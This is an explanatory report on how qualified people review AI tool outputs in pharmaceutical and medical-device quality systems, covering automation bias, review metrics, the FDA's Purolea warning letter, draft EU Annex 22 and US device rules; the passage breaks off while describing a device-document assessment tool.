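# Human review of AI outputs in regulated quality systems: source citations, confirmation steps and what reviewers do

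## What a reviewer checks in a quality system, and how checks fail

A quality system is the set of procedures, records and responsibilities a regulated company uses to show that it makes and checks its products as the rules require. Makers of medicines and medical devices must have one. Companies have begun to use AI tools in these systems, many of them built on large language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt), and they ask a qualified person to check the output before anyone relies on it. This arrangement is usually called human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person decides after seeing the tool's output. Verification means comparing that output with the approved document or original record it should match. A person can be in the loop without verifying anything, and the difference is hard to see from the outside.

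The FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009), the US edition of an internationally agreed model, describes four parts of a quality system: monitoring of processes and products, corrective and preventive action, control of changes, and review by management. The model is non-binding guidance, but regional regulations require an independent quality unit with authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and products. In the US, the binding rules for making medicines are the current good manufacturing practice regulations (CGMP, or GMP elsewhere), which the government publishes online in the eCFR. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* lets the quality unit reject materials, finished drugs and any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. *Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve all production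 and control records.

### Documents, revisions and deviations

A controlled document is a procedure, specification or master record that the company has approved, that carries a version, and is valid only in its current revision. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the documentation chapter of the EU's GMP guide, divides paperwork into instructions and records. Instructions tell staff what to do. The most familiar are standard operating procedures (SOPs), which give directions for a particular operation. Authorised people should approve, sign and date them, and each needs a unique identity and an effective date. Records are evidence of what staff did. A batch processing record, for instance, holds the quantities weighed, the results of checks during production, the initials of whoever carried out each significant step, and notes on special problems.

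A revision is one edition of a controlled document. When revision 7 takes effect, it supersedes revision 6, and anyone still working from revision 6 is following the wrong rules, even if only one number changed. In its 2025 consultation draft of *Chapter 4*, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, says companies should control the issue, revision, superseding and withdrawal of every document and keep revision histories. Regulators had finished reviewing comments on that draft by the time of a 2026 industry conference, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026).

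A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or specification, which the company must classify and investigate. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*. Staff record the event, rate its severity, contain the immediate problem and look for the root cause. They then propose, approve and carry out corrective and preventive actions, and someone checks that the actions worked before the case closes. The person who investigates is not allowed to approve the resulting actions.

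Deviations are normally classed as minor, major or critical, but the definitions vary. Under Law Insider's *Deviation Minor definition*, a clause from a database of contract wording, a deviation is minor if it has no effect on product quality or release, and major if the effect is unclear or potential. GMP Publishing's *Criticality classifications of deviations* (2020) defines a major deviation as one that is not critical and does not put the patient at risk. An event with an unclear effect on the product is therefore major under the first definition but hard to classify under the second. The reviewer has to open the current revision of the plant's own procedure, because it determines how the event is classified there.

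### Where AI tools enter

When an AI tool drafts or revises a procedure, a reviewer compares the text with the regulations, specifications and older procedures it must follow.

*From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) describes a tool that extracts structured data from batch records, which can run past 100 pages of tables, calculations and handwriting. The paper puts manual quality review at about three hours per record. On one example document, the tool earned a composite confidence score of 89.13%, labelled "Excellent", but its field-level accuracy was 79.02%. A reviewer who took the composite score for the chance that any given field is right would overrate the tool by about ten points. Researchers at MasterControl, a quality-software vendor, built the tool and did the scoring, and the trial covered only three records.

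Some tools answer staff questions about procedures. An operator who asks one how long to rinse a vessel may act on the reply without anyone reviewing or signing it.

In the design Rombach and colleagues describe for classifying deviations, software assembles a prompt from the deviation description, excerpts of the relevant procedures and the pattern of past severity ratings. The language model replies with one of three permitted words. The software checks that the word is on the list and that "critical" triggers the mandatory notification to the regulator, so an incorrect "minor" still passes. Rombach and colleagues note that a process engine can verify that a step occurred and that the output has the right format, but not that the judgement is sound. Their position paper reports no trial, though this point hardly needs trial evidence.

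### A pressure drop, proposed as minor

A hypothetical plant uses such a tool to propose a class for every deviation report and cite the clause of the procedure that supports it. A reviewer must compare the proposal with the current revision of the procedure and sign. The plant handles 400 of these outputs a month, and 5% of them, or 20, are wrong. Both figures are assumptions, and a real plant would have to measure its own.

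The deviation here comes from a worked example in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for keeping one record of work that people and AI agents share. The pressure in an isolator, a sealed chamber that keeps a sterile medicine away from room air, falls to 8.2 millibar during a batch and stays below the 10.0 minimum for six minutes. The tool proposes classifying the deviation as "minor" and cites clause 6.3 of the plant's classification procedure. The clause and its limits are invented for the example. In revision 6, the clause allows "minor" for a pressure loss of up to ten minutes. Revision 7, in force for two weeks, cuts that to five, but the tool's files still hold revision 6.

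To review an output properly before signing, the reviewer has to open the source, confirm its revision, find the clause, compare it with the output, look for anything missing, decide, and record the decision. The check can fail at any of these steps.

The tool probably displays the text of clause 6.3 beside its proposal. A reviewer who reads only that extract has read a passage that the tool selected, from whatever file it holds, without opening the source itself. There is also more than one source to open. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* example, the pressure trace is in the plant's process-data archive, the deviation record in the electronic quality system, the shift leader's note on a management board, and the batch record in a business system, a paper file or both. A reviewer may be tempted to check only the one that is easiest to reach.

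The reviewer next checks the revision. Revision 6 is a genuine, approved text with signatures on it, and its wording doesn't show that it is out of date, so the reviewer has to look up its status in the system that controls the document. The newest file is not always the one in force, because a company may approve a revision weeks before its effective date. The pressure limit that governed the batch is normally the one that applied at 03:14 that night, whereas the classification normally follows the procedure in force on the day of classification.

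Clause numbers also change between revisions. If revision 7 has an extra paragraph, clause 6.3 may now deal with temperature. A hurried reviewer who searches the document for "pressure" and settles on the first passage that looks right may read the limit for a different room.

Comparison involves checking two easily confused claims, one about what the procedure allows and one about what happened. Clause 6.3 settles only what is allowed. To check what happened, the reviewer needs the pressure trace, because the deviation report is somebody's summary of it. If the report gives "about five minutes" and that figure is wrong, the tool and the reviewer can both repeat the error. The tool's written reasons are not much help here and need checking too. Rombach and colleagues caution that a language model's rationale is reconstructed after the fact and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

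Checking for omissions is probably the hardest step, because nothing on the screen marks them. Suppose clause 6.5 bars the class "minor" whenever vials stood open during the pressure loss, and the tool's proposal doesn't mention that clause. The reviewer can confirm every line of the proposal and still sign off the wrong class. This problem predates AI. Agarwal and colleagues list missing authorisation signatures among the things that quality reviewers may overlook in manual batch records.

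By the time the reviewer decides, the tool's suggested class, "minor", has been on the screen for several minutes. Accepting it takes a click, while changing it to "major" can mean a written justification, a longer investigation and perhaps a delayed batch. Plants already had this imbalance, but the tool adds a ready-made answer, which in this case is the one that takes less work.

Last, the reviewer checks the record. The inspector in the CHAP example arrives perhaps six months later and wants to know whether the company should have released the batch, who released it, on what evidence and under which procedure. An entry with a name, a time and the word "accepted" shows only who released it. PIC/S asks in its draft that records show what people decided and why, including what influenced the decision at the time. On a natural reading, that includes the tool's proposal. The draft also makes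 the company accountable for the integrity of any record that AI produces.

### Three kinds of error

The plant's 20 wrong outputs a month are not all wrong in the same way.

Some AI outputs contain a false statement. For example, the tool may report that a pressure loss lasted four minutes when the trace shows six, or cite clause 6.3 for a limit that the clause does not contain. A reviewer who compares the output with the right documents has a good chance of catching the error because the two visibly disagree.

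Others contain a true statement with the wrong source. The five-minute limit is correct, but the citation leads to a cleaning procedure or a superseded revision. An experienced reviewer who knows the limit by heart will approve the statement because it is right. Later, an inspector follows the citation and finds nothing that supports the decision. Citing an old revision can produce either kind of error. If revision 7 kept the clause unchanged, the statement is true and only the source is wrong. If the limit changed, as it did in the example, the statement itself is now false.

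An output can omit something that would change the decision, such as clause 6.5 or the fact that vials were open, even if every sentence is accurate and every citation leads to the right place. Extraction tools also omit content. On the document where the MasterControl tool scored 89.13% overall, it scored 69.30% on context-aware coverage, one of the measures of how much of the original reached the output. Comparing the output with its cited sources will not expose an omission, so the reviewer has to start from the procedure and the original records and look for anything missing from the output. This takes longer and depends far more on knowing the process.

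### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. A reviewer shows this bias by accepting the tool's "minor" classification even though the pressure trace in front of them points the other way, or by never looking at the trace because the tool raised no alarm. Reviewers don't have to be lazy to do this. At the example plant the tool is right 19 times out of 20, so trusting it is usually sensible, but the habit does harm when the tool is wrong. Expertise doesn't obviously prevent the bias either, since a reviewer who knows the procedure well has more reason to feel that a plausible answer doesn't need to be looked up. Much of the experimental evidence comes from aviation and medicine, so the strength of the bias among quality reviewers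 is largely inferred.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Someone who sees the same warning every day eventually dismisses it without reading it. A single reviewer handling all 400 outputs would see the same confirmation box about 20 times each working day. Unlike automation bias, habituation does not depend on trust in the tool, so a reviewer who is suspicious of AI could still click through a box whose wording never changes. Telling staff about the 5% error rate might therefore reduce automation bias without reducing habituation. Habituation also affects people who sign paper batch records, who have seen the same signature block thousands of times.

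### Detection rate, false rejection rate and verification behaviour

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of the month's 20, the rate is 60%, and the other eight go into the record with a signature. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject or change. If they do this to 19 of the 380 correct proposals, the rate is 5%.

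A company needs both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. Either one alone can make a useless reviewer look perfect, since rejecting every proposal gives a perfect detection rate and accepting every proposal gives a false rejection rate of zero. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either, because accepting all 400 proposals unread gives the right answer 95% of the time.

The company also has to decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer may correctly change a classification from "minor" to "major" but for the wrong reason, or correct the classification and leave an incorrect citation in place. Reviewers might also catch nearly all false statements and almost no omissions, in which case a single detection rate for both would depend mostly on the mix of errors that month. In daily work nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so measuring detection requires a test set with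 a known number of deliberately planted errors.

Verification behaviour is what reviewers do before they decide, including whether they open the source, which revision they open and how long they spend on it. Software can log this during normal work, without anyone planting errors to test reviewers. The logs are better evidence that a check was missed than that it was done. If a procedure stayed open for four minutes, the reviewer may have read it carefully or taken a phone call. If nobody opened it, the reviewer did not compare the output with the current revision, unless they had another copy.

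A confirmation step is anything the software asks of the reviewer before an output is accepted, from a tick box to a signature. At the end of the month, the plant's log shows 400 completed confirmations out of 400. The log would look the same whether the reviewer compared every proposal with revision 7 and found nothing to change or clicked through the whole month's proposals in an hour. The completion figure therefore doesn't measure the detection rate or the false rejection rate, or show whether anyone opened a source. In the PIC/S draft, a signature establishes accountability, and its meaning, such as review or approval, should be clear. It identifies the person accountable for calling the pressure drop minor, even if that person never opened revision 7.

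## Finding out what the rules require in medicines manufacturing

Very little law addresses whether a signature like that one is enough. The US FDA has no AI-specific provision to cite against a drug maker, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory noted in *Won’t Get Fooled Again*, so it applies the ordinary CGMP regulations. The European Union has drafted an annex on AI for its GMP guide and is still revising it. The clearest official statement so far about reviewing AI output in a medicines plant is a warning letter to a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan.

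A warning letter is a formal notice that the FDA has found significant violations at one company and expects it to correct them. It is not a regulation and does not bind other companies, but their quality staff read these letters to see how the FDA applies broadly worded rules.

### The Purolea letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a letter issued in April, describes what investigators found during three days at the company in October 2025. AI was one of several problems. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms and had accepted its suppliers' test certificates without checking them. The FDA also considered two of the company's products, for shingles and genital herpes, to be unapproved new drugs.

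The passage on AI is part of the finding against the quality unit, which had not made sure that staff followed written procedures or reviewed batch records before release. The company told investigators that it used AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The FDA blacked out what appears to be the product's name. The agents had written drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the templates for each batch record.

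Purolea was therefore in a worse position than the plant with the pressure drop, where a reviewer who doubts the tool can check revision 7 of the classification procedure, which people wrote and approved. At Purolea, the AI had written the equivalent procedure. The plant had no independent document to compare it with, so anyone checking it would have had to go back to the regulations, the chemistry and the process itself.

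The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The agency wrote that a company that uses AI to help write documents must review them to ensure that they are accurate and "actually compliant with CGMP". Purolea's violation was failing to do this review, and the FDA did not identify any errors in the AI-written documents. On this reading, a company whose AI drafts were all correct would still break the rule if its quality unit never reviewed them.

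The other provision in the AI passage is 21 CFR 211.100, which covers written procedures for production and process control. The FDA reads it as requiring process validation, so before distributing a product, a company must have evidence that its manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. Purolea had no such evidence. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the legal requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter to the owner, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

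A careful reader in the quality unit might have caught a wrong limit in a specification, but reading the agent's output would not have revealed the missing process validation to someone who didn't already know the rule. The omission of clause 6.5 in the pressure-drop example was the same kind of error, but here the agent left out a legal duty that applies to the whole plant. Kalie Richardson, an attorney whom Eglovitch (2026) interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, concluded that nobody at the company "knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". She thought the agency objected only to documents that no one had reviewed, not to drafting with AI.

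Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA said that if the company resumed, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised human representative of the quality unit. It cited 211.22 and 211.100 as authority, along with section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug made outside CGMP counts as adulterated. It also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation.

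Anyone working out what the FDA requires should read the letter itself, because accounts of it add a good deal. Mondaq's legal commentary *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reads "between the lines" and concludes that companies should keep audit trails showing that reviewers find and fix gaps in AI-written content. That is sensible advice, but the FDA did not mention audit trails for AI. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace that the FDA expects companies to validate AI software for each specific GMP use. That expectation may well follow from older rules on computer systems, but the only validation mentioned in the letter's passage on AI is of the manufacturing process. Richardson's remark that the AI documents were "completely inaccurate" also goes further than anything the agency wrote about them.

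Lawyers mostly agree about how much weight to give the case. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes it as the first time the FDA has cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI in its CGMP duties. James Boiani of the law firm Epstein Becker Green told BioSpace that it was a traditional action over a missing quality unit, except that software had replaced the people. Arnall Golden Gregory said that one letter does not make a trend. The case was also easy because the company had reviewed nothing, so the FDA did not have to decide whether a hurried review would have been enough.

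### "Any output", and how much review

The condition in the letter applied to one company, and only if it resumed production. In May 2026 Michael Davis, then the acting director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, stated it as a general rule. The trade publication Inside Health Policy reported his words, and National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reprints them. Davis said AI can be a legitimate aid, but an expert human representative of the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output "before it can be acted upon". Treating AI as a substitute for human expert judgement, he said, would be a CGMP violation. A senior official's public statement carries less weight than guidance, but Davis is still in a position to act on his, because the FDA made him permanent director in September, according to BioSpace's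 *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*.

Davis's version differs from the letter in two ways that matter when designing a review. First, the letter calls for an *authorised* person and Davis for an *expert* one. A company can authorise someone by adding a name to a list, and Purolea's reply about process validation shows what happens when the people in charge lack the knowledge. Second, Davis puts the review before any use of the output. That suits a draft procedure, which has to wait for approval anyway, but it works much less well for a question-answering tool. If an operator asked such a tool how long to rinse a vessel, Davis's sentence, read literally, would require someone in the quality unit to approve the answer before the operator started rinsing. He probably did not have that case in mind, but his wording doesn't exclude it.

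In the same National Law Review article, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green asked how much review the FDA requires. One answer would be a sliding scale, with staff needing to check less as the company shows its tool to be more reliable. That would reward companies for buying or building better tools. Without a clear answer, the lawyers argued, quality staff have good reason to keep checking as much as they do now, since they may be held responsible for any errors they miss.

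The complaint is fair, though the vagueness is older than AI. Section 211.22(c) has always required a quality unit to approve procedures but has never specified how closely it must read them. This was tolerable because someone who knew the process had usually written the draft, and because people can write only so many drafts in a month. An AI tool removes both safeguards. At the plant in the example, "any output" means all 400 proposed classifications a month, including the 380 that are right. The FDA has fixed the number of reviews at 400 but not their depth, so the easiest way to comply on paper is to make each one quick.

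The one standard in the letter concerns the result. The company must review its documents to ensure that they are accurate and compliant, and clicking to approve a wrong limit hardly meets that standard. An inspector can apply the standard after someone has found an error, but it gives a quality manager little help in deciding beforehand whether a reviewer should spend two minutes or twenty on a proposal.

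More detailed guidance may come. In February 2026 the drug centre listed the draft guidances it planned for the year, and the Epstein Becker Green lawyers thought some of them might help. They also imagined a voluntary programme in which the FDA would assess AI tools, so that manufacturers didn't each have to validate the same product. Pollard told BioSpace in July that she expected guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years. These are lawyers' forecasts, and the FDA hasn't committed to any of them.

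### What the European draft covers

In July 2025, European regulators opened a consultation on a new Annex 22, "Artificial Intelligence", to the EU's GMP guide. A working group of GMP inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, drafted it with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The new annex supplements Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. It came out alongside revisions of Annex 11 and of Chapter 4, on documentation.

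PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models trained on data and used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Examples include predicting and classifying data. A model must be static, so that it does not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, so that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The drafters therefore concluded that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

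Under the 2025 draft annex, a company may not use a language model for critical work, even if a person checks every output. It may use one for non-critical work, but staff with adequate qualifications and training must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose, an arrangement the drafters call human-in-the-loop. For such uses, the company may apply the rest of the annex where it fits.

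The effect on the tools in the previous section depends on which uses count as critical, and the draft doesn't list them. Classifying deviations looks critical, since wrongly labeling one "minor" can cut an investigation short while the batch goes on to patients. A language model that proposes the class would then fall under the ban, but a conventional classifier trained on past deviations could qualify. It is less clear whether drafting procedures is critical. A wrong limit in a cleaning procedure can harm a patient, but only after people have approved the text, so a company could argue that the impact is not direct. The draft also excludes language models by name, even though a model that is frozen and set up to always return the same words for the same prompt arguably meets both of the conditions from which the drafters derived the ban.

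The EU draft and the Purolea letter therefore differ most on documents like Purolea's. The FDA told the company, which had used AI to write specifications and master production records, that it could do so again if its quality unit reviewed the results. Under the EU draft, a language model probably could not write these documents if an inspector regarded that work as critical. A company that supplies both markets would have to plan for the stricter reading or keep separate practices.

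### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply to models within the annex's scope that provide input to a decision made by a person, but only "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". Under clause 3.3, the company's description of what the model is for must include the responsibility of the operator, the person who makes the decision. The company must also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would in any other manual process. Clause 10.5 also requires the company to keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model, the clause may also require "a consistent review and/or test of every output", following a written procedure.

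In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari described this as a trade in which a company may test its model less if the person who reviews the model's output becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. In his experience, the human side is harder because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

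Suppose the example plant replaces its language model with a conventional classifier and tests it on only a small set of old deviations. The plant must state in the intended use that a named role compares each proposed class with the procedure in force and decides the class. Under clause 3.1, an expert in the process takes responsibility for that description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing begins. The plant then needs to train reviewers and monitor their work. The usual model is visual inspection of filled vials, where companies periodically test inspectors on sets of vials with known defects. A plant that monitors reviewers "like any other manual process" would do something similar with deviation reports, but few plants are likely to have such a test for the people who approve classifications.

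Relying on human review in place of some testing makes sense only if the reviewer makes up for the missing tests. The draft doesn't specify how far a company may reduce testing before the clauses apply, and it doesn't define "consistent performance". A reviewer who accepts all 400 proposals is perfectly consistent, so the company has to decide for itself that performance means catching errors. Because the company tested the model less, nobody knows very well how often it is wrong or on which kinds of case, which the reviewer would want to know in order to be suspicious at the right moments.

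The wording also leaves a gap when a company tests its model fully but still keeps a human reviewer. Such a company does not meet the condition, so on a literal reading it need not monitor the reviewer. Yet a well-tested model will make few mistakes, and a reviewer who seldom sees one is probably prone to automation bias. Without monitoring, the company would have no evidence of what the reviewer adds, despite having solid evidence about the model.

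Still, clause 10.5 addresses how much review is needed, which the FDA has left open. It ties the amount to the risk and to how well the company has tested the model, roughly the sliding scale that the Epstein Becker Green lawyers wanted. The European draft applies that scale only to static, deterministic models. The FDA's "any output" wording has no such scale, but it also covers language models.

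### What people must decide before the model goes live

Several other clauses give people work to do, nearly all of it before any reviewer sees a live output. Clause 4.2 makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, the results a model must reach in testing before the company can use it. The company must document and approve these criteria before the test starts, so that nobody can choose a pass mark after seeing the score. The criteria may differ between subgroups, such as sites or types of defect, which is important for deviations. If 8 of the plant's 400 deviations in a month are critical, a model that called all eight "minor" and got everything else right would score 98% overall but fail a separate criterion for critical deviations.

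Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", says that the acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. It adds that this implies knowing how well that process performs, so the company has to measure its staff's performance first. The tool in the example is right 95% of the time. It fails if the plant's staff, working without it, choose the right class 97% of the time, and passes if they do so 92% of the time. Few plants know how often their staff are right. To find out, a plant would need to take a sample of old deviations, establish the correct class for each one, and compare it with the class staff chose at the time. For the test data, clause 5.3 suggests that several experts verify the labels independently, and the same method would work for the baseline.

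It is less clear how 4.3 works when a person still makes the decision, because the model has not quite replaced anything. The plant needs to know whether a reviewer does better with the tool than without it. A tool that scores 95% alone could make the combined result better or worse than before, depending on which of its errors the reviewer catches and which correct judgements the reviewer abandons because of it. The draft does not require testing the reviewer and tool together.

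Under clause 8.2, the system should record during testing which features of the data contributed to each classification, using methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how strongly each feature influenced the model's answer. Someone must then review those features, in proportion to the risk, as part of approving the test results. The review is meant to catch models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, one of Bhandari's clients had a deviation classifier that relied on words such as "sterile" and so underrated events at a packaging site. But the review takes place only once, when the company approves the tests, so clause 8.2 does not ensure that the person who signs off a classification months later will see any explanation of it.

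Under clause 9.2, a model should make a prediction only when suitable. The company sets a threshold, and if the model's confidence score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided". Presumably those cases go to a person, although the clause does not specify who takes them or what that person should see. A threshold is only as reliable as the score it uses, and on one document the composite score from MasterControl's batch-record tool was well above its accuracy on individual fields. Clause 9.1 requires the system to log confidence scores during testing where applicable, which gives a company the data to check whether high scores go with correct answers, though the company is not told to do so.

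### Where the draft stands

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting with industry in February 2026, trade associations asked for more flexibility, including the use of generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the request to the people revising the annex, according to EMA's (2026) notes. They also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because so much depends on context.

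The exclusion of language models has looked less certain since then. In *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, which announced a meeting on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA acknowledged that the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The drafting group wanted expert advice on guardrails, meaning controls that block, detect or contain a model's bad outputs. It asked what level and form of human oversight a company would still need with guardrails in place, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are classes of critical decision for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

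If the answer to the last of these questions is no, and the final annex admits language models to critical work, human review will probably be one of the conditions, and plants will depend on it where the 2025 draft would have excluded such models. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), human oversight had 35 minutes on the open day, followed by 20 minutes of questions. Speakers from industry and professional associations led all six topics. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one yet.

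In August, Drapeau (2026) argued in *The Ban May Not Survive. It Does Not Matter* that the outcome may matter less than it seems, because language models would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the annex even without the exclusion. Companies must show that test data played no part in training, but a company that buys a language model does not know what its developer trained it on. The model generates its explanations after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. Drapeau has a point as long as clauses 6, 8 and 9 stay as they are, but the drafters could relax them, and the workshop questions on validating probabilistic models suggest that they are considering it.

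The expected publication date of the final Annex 22 has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027. Sources that give the earlier date are repeating what EMA told industry in February. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a 16 June meeting of its data steering group, give the new date and record a plan to discuss aligning the annex with forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. Bhandari's column, dated 4 November 2026, still describes Annex 22 as a consultation draft. Until the final text appears, inspectors cannot hold a company to clause 3.3 or 10.5, but the existing GMP guide applies to AI tools.

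### What a company has to settle for itself

Neither the FDA's letter nor the European draft requires source citations or specifies their form, so a tool could give a document number, a link to the exact clause or the quoted passage. They don't specify the form of the confirmation step either. The phrases "reviewed and cleared" and "according to a procedure" would cover a tick box, a typed reason or a second person's signature. The rules on electronic signatures govern the act of signing, but not what a reviewer must do first. Neither regulator has stated whether a reviewer must open the source document, or what share of wrong outputs reviewers have to catch.

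This leaves the company to write its own procedure for reviewing AI output, and inspectors can then check whether staff follow it. One finding against Purolea, under 21 CFR 211.22(d), was that its quality unit had not ensured that staff established procedures or followed them. If a plant's procedure says "the reviewer opens the current revision for every proposal", inspectors can check its logs to see whether reviewers did so. If reviewers skip the step when they are busy, the plant has a violation that a vaguer procedure would have hidden. Some companies will conclude that they should promise as little as possible, even though an empty procedure is a poor response to a regulator who expects AI documents to be accurate and compliant, and does not reduce the 20 wrong classifications a month.

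## Finding out what the rules require for medical devices and in other regulated sectors

Companies that make medical devices for the US market follow 21 CFR Part 820, most of which the FDA rewrote in 2024. The new version, the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), took effect on 2 February 2026. It does not mention AI, so a device maker, like a medicines company, has to work out how general rules apply to a tool that drafts or assesses documents.

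### How the US regulation takes over ISO 13485

FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) kept the scope of the old regulation but replaced most of its detailed requirements with a reference to ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. This incorporation by reference gives the standard legal force without reprinting it. Section 820.10 of eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) requires manufacturers to document a quality system that complies with the applicable parts of ISO 13485. A device made in breach of the regulation counts as adulterated. If the standard conflicts with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or its regulations, US law prevails.

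The regulation names the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of questions and answers, a later edition would bind US manufacturers only after the agency evaluated it and amended the rule. A reviewer who checks an AI-drafted procedure against the newest ISO text could therefore be using the wrong edition. This is the reverse of the revision 6 problem in the pressure-drop example.

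ISO (2016) gives some ordinary words a special meaning. When it requires a company to document something, the company must also establish, implement and maintain it. A written procedure for reviewing AI output would not meet such a requirement if nobody followed it.

Clause 4.2.4 covers document control. According to the compliance site ISO 13485 Expert, it requires a company to approve documents for adequacy before issuing them, re-approve them after updates, identify the current revision, make the relevant version available wherever people use it, and prevent unintended use of obsolete documents. MedDeviceGuide also lists control of documents from outside the company, which would cover regulations and standards. A tool that answers questions from its own stored copies is arguably one of the places where people use these documents, so leaving a superseded procedure in its files would be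 a document-control failure even before anyone acts on it.

The FDA added some requirements of its own, two of which give a reviewer specific things to check. Before releasing labelling, the manufacturer must ensure that it has been examined for accuracy, including the device identifier, the expiry date and the instructions for storage, handling and any further processing. For complaints about a possible device failure, a company may skip the investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. If an AI tool matches a new complaint to an old one and proposes no further action, the reviewer has to open the earlier investigation and decide whether the two failures are alike, because the tool's claim that they are is the only justification for not investigating.

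FDA investigators can now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation had exempted. They could therefore see an internal audit finding that staff approve AI drafts without opening the source. This gives the company a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to avoid auditing for it.

### Matching the testing to the risk

Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 covers software used in the quality system. According to an audit checklist in SafetyCulture's public library, the clause requires a company to have procedures for validating this software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. Validation means establishing that the software is fit for its intended use.

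FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how to scale validation effort. The guidance is non-binding and expressly includes AI and machine-learning tools. A manufacturer starts with the intended use of each feature. Software that automates a quality-system process or maintains a quality record needs validation, while a general email program does not.

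The manufacturer then considers what would happen if the feature failed. A feature has a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The analysis must include reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. For high-risk features, the FDA suggests more rigorous work, such as scripted testing, where testers follow written steps and compare the results with the expected ones. For other features, the manufacturer may choose unscripted testing, where testers explore the software or guess at ways to break it.

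The examples don't settle whether AI tools are high risk. Software that routes corrective actions, logs complaints or automates procedure management is generally not high risk. Software is generally high risk if it decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review, or if it produces the instructions patients need to operate a device safely. The example about instructions makes no exception for drafts that a person reviews, so a company using a language model to write instructions for use should probably treat it as high risk even if staff read the drafts carefully.

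A human check can lower the risk class. In one of the FDA's examples, software automatically reorders manufacturing materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, they should reject any wrong ones, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high and the manufacturer has to test more.

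Like draft Annex 22, the FDA guidance lets human review justify less testing, but it doesn't require the company to monitor the reviewer. This approach suits materials better than documents. Someone checking a delivery can read the container's label, which doesn't come from the restocking software, whereas a person reviewing an AI assessment starts from the software's own answer, often with passages the software chose. That check is less independent, so it is a weaker reason to test less. A reviewer accepting a wrong answer is surely a reasonably foreseeable failure, and the guidance allows a company to include it in the risk analysis.

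For each feature, the FDA recommends recording the intended use, the risk result, the tests, any problems found and how the company resolved them, and a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, with the tester's name and the date. It prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots. These recommendations cover testing the software but not what a company should keep from each later review.

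### A tool that assesses device documents

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a tool for checking medical device documents against requirements. Experts first write the requirements, for example that a study of a blood glucose meter must include at least two meters. A language model then proposes a label for each requirement ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), gives a reason and quotes the passages it relied on. An expert checks the proposal against the source, and only the expert's decision enters the quality record.

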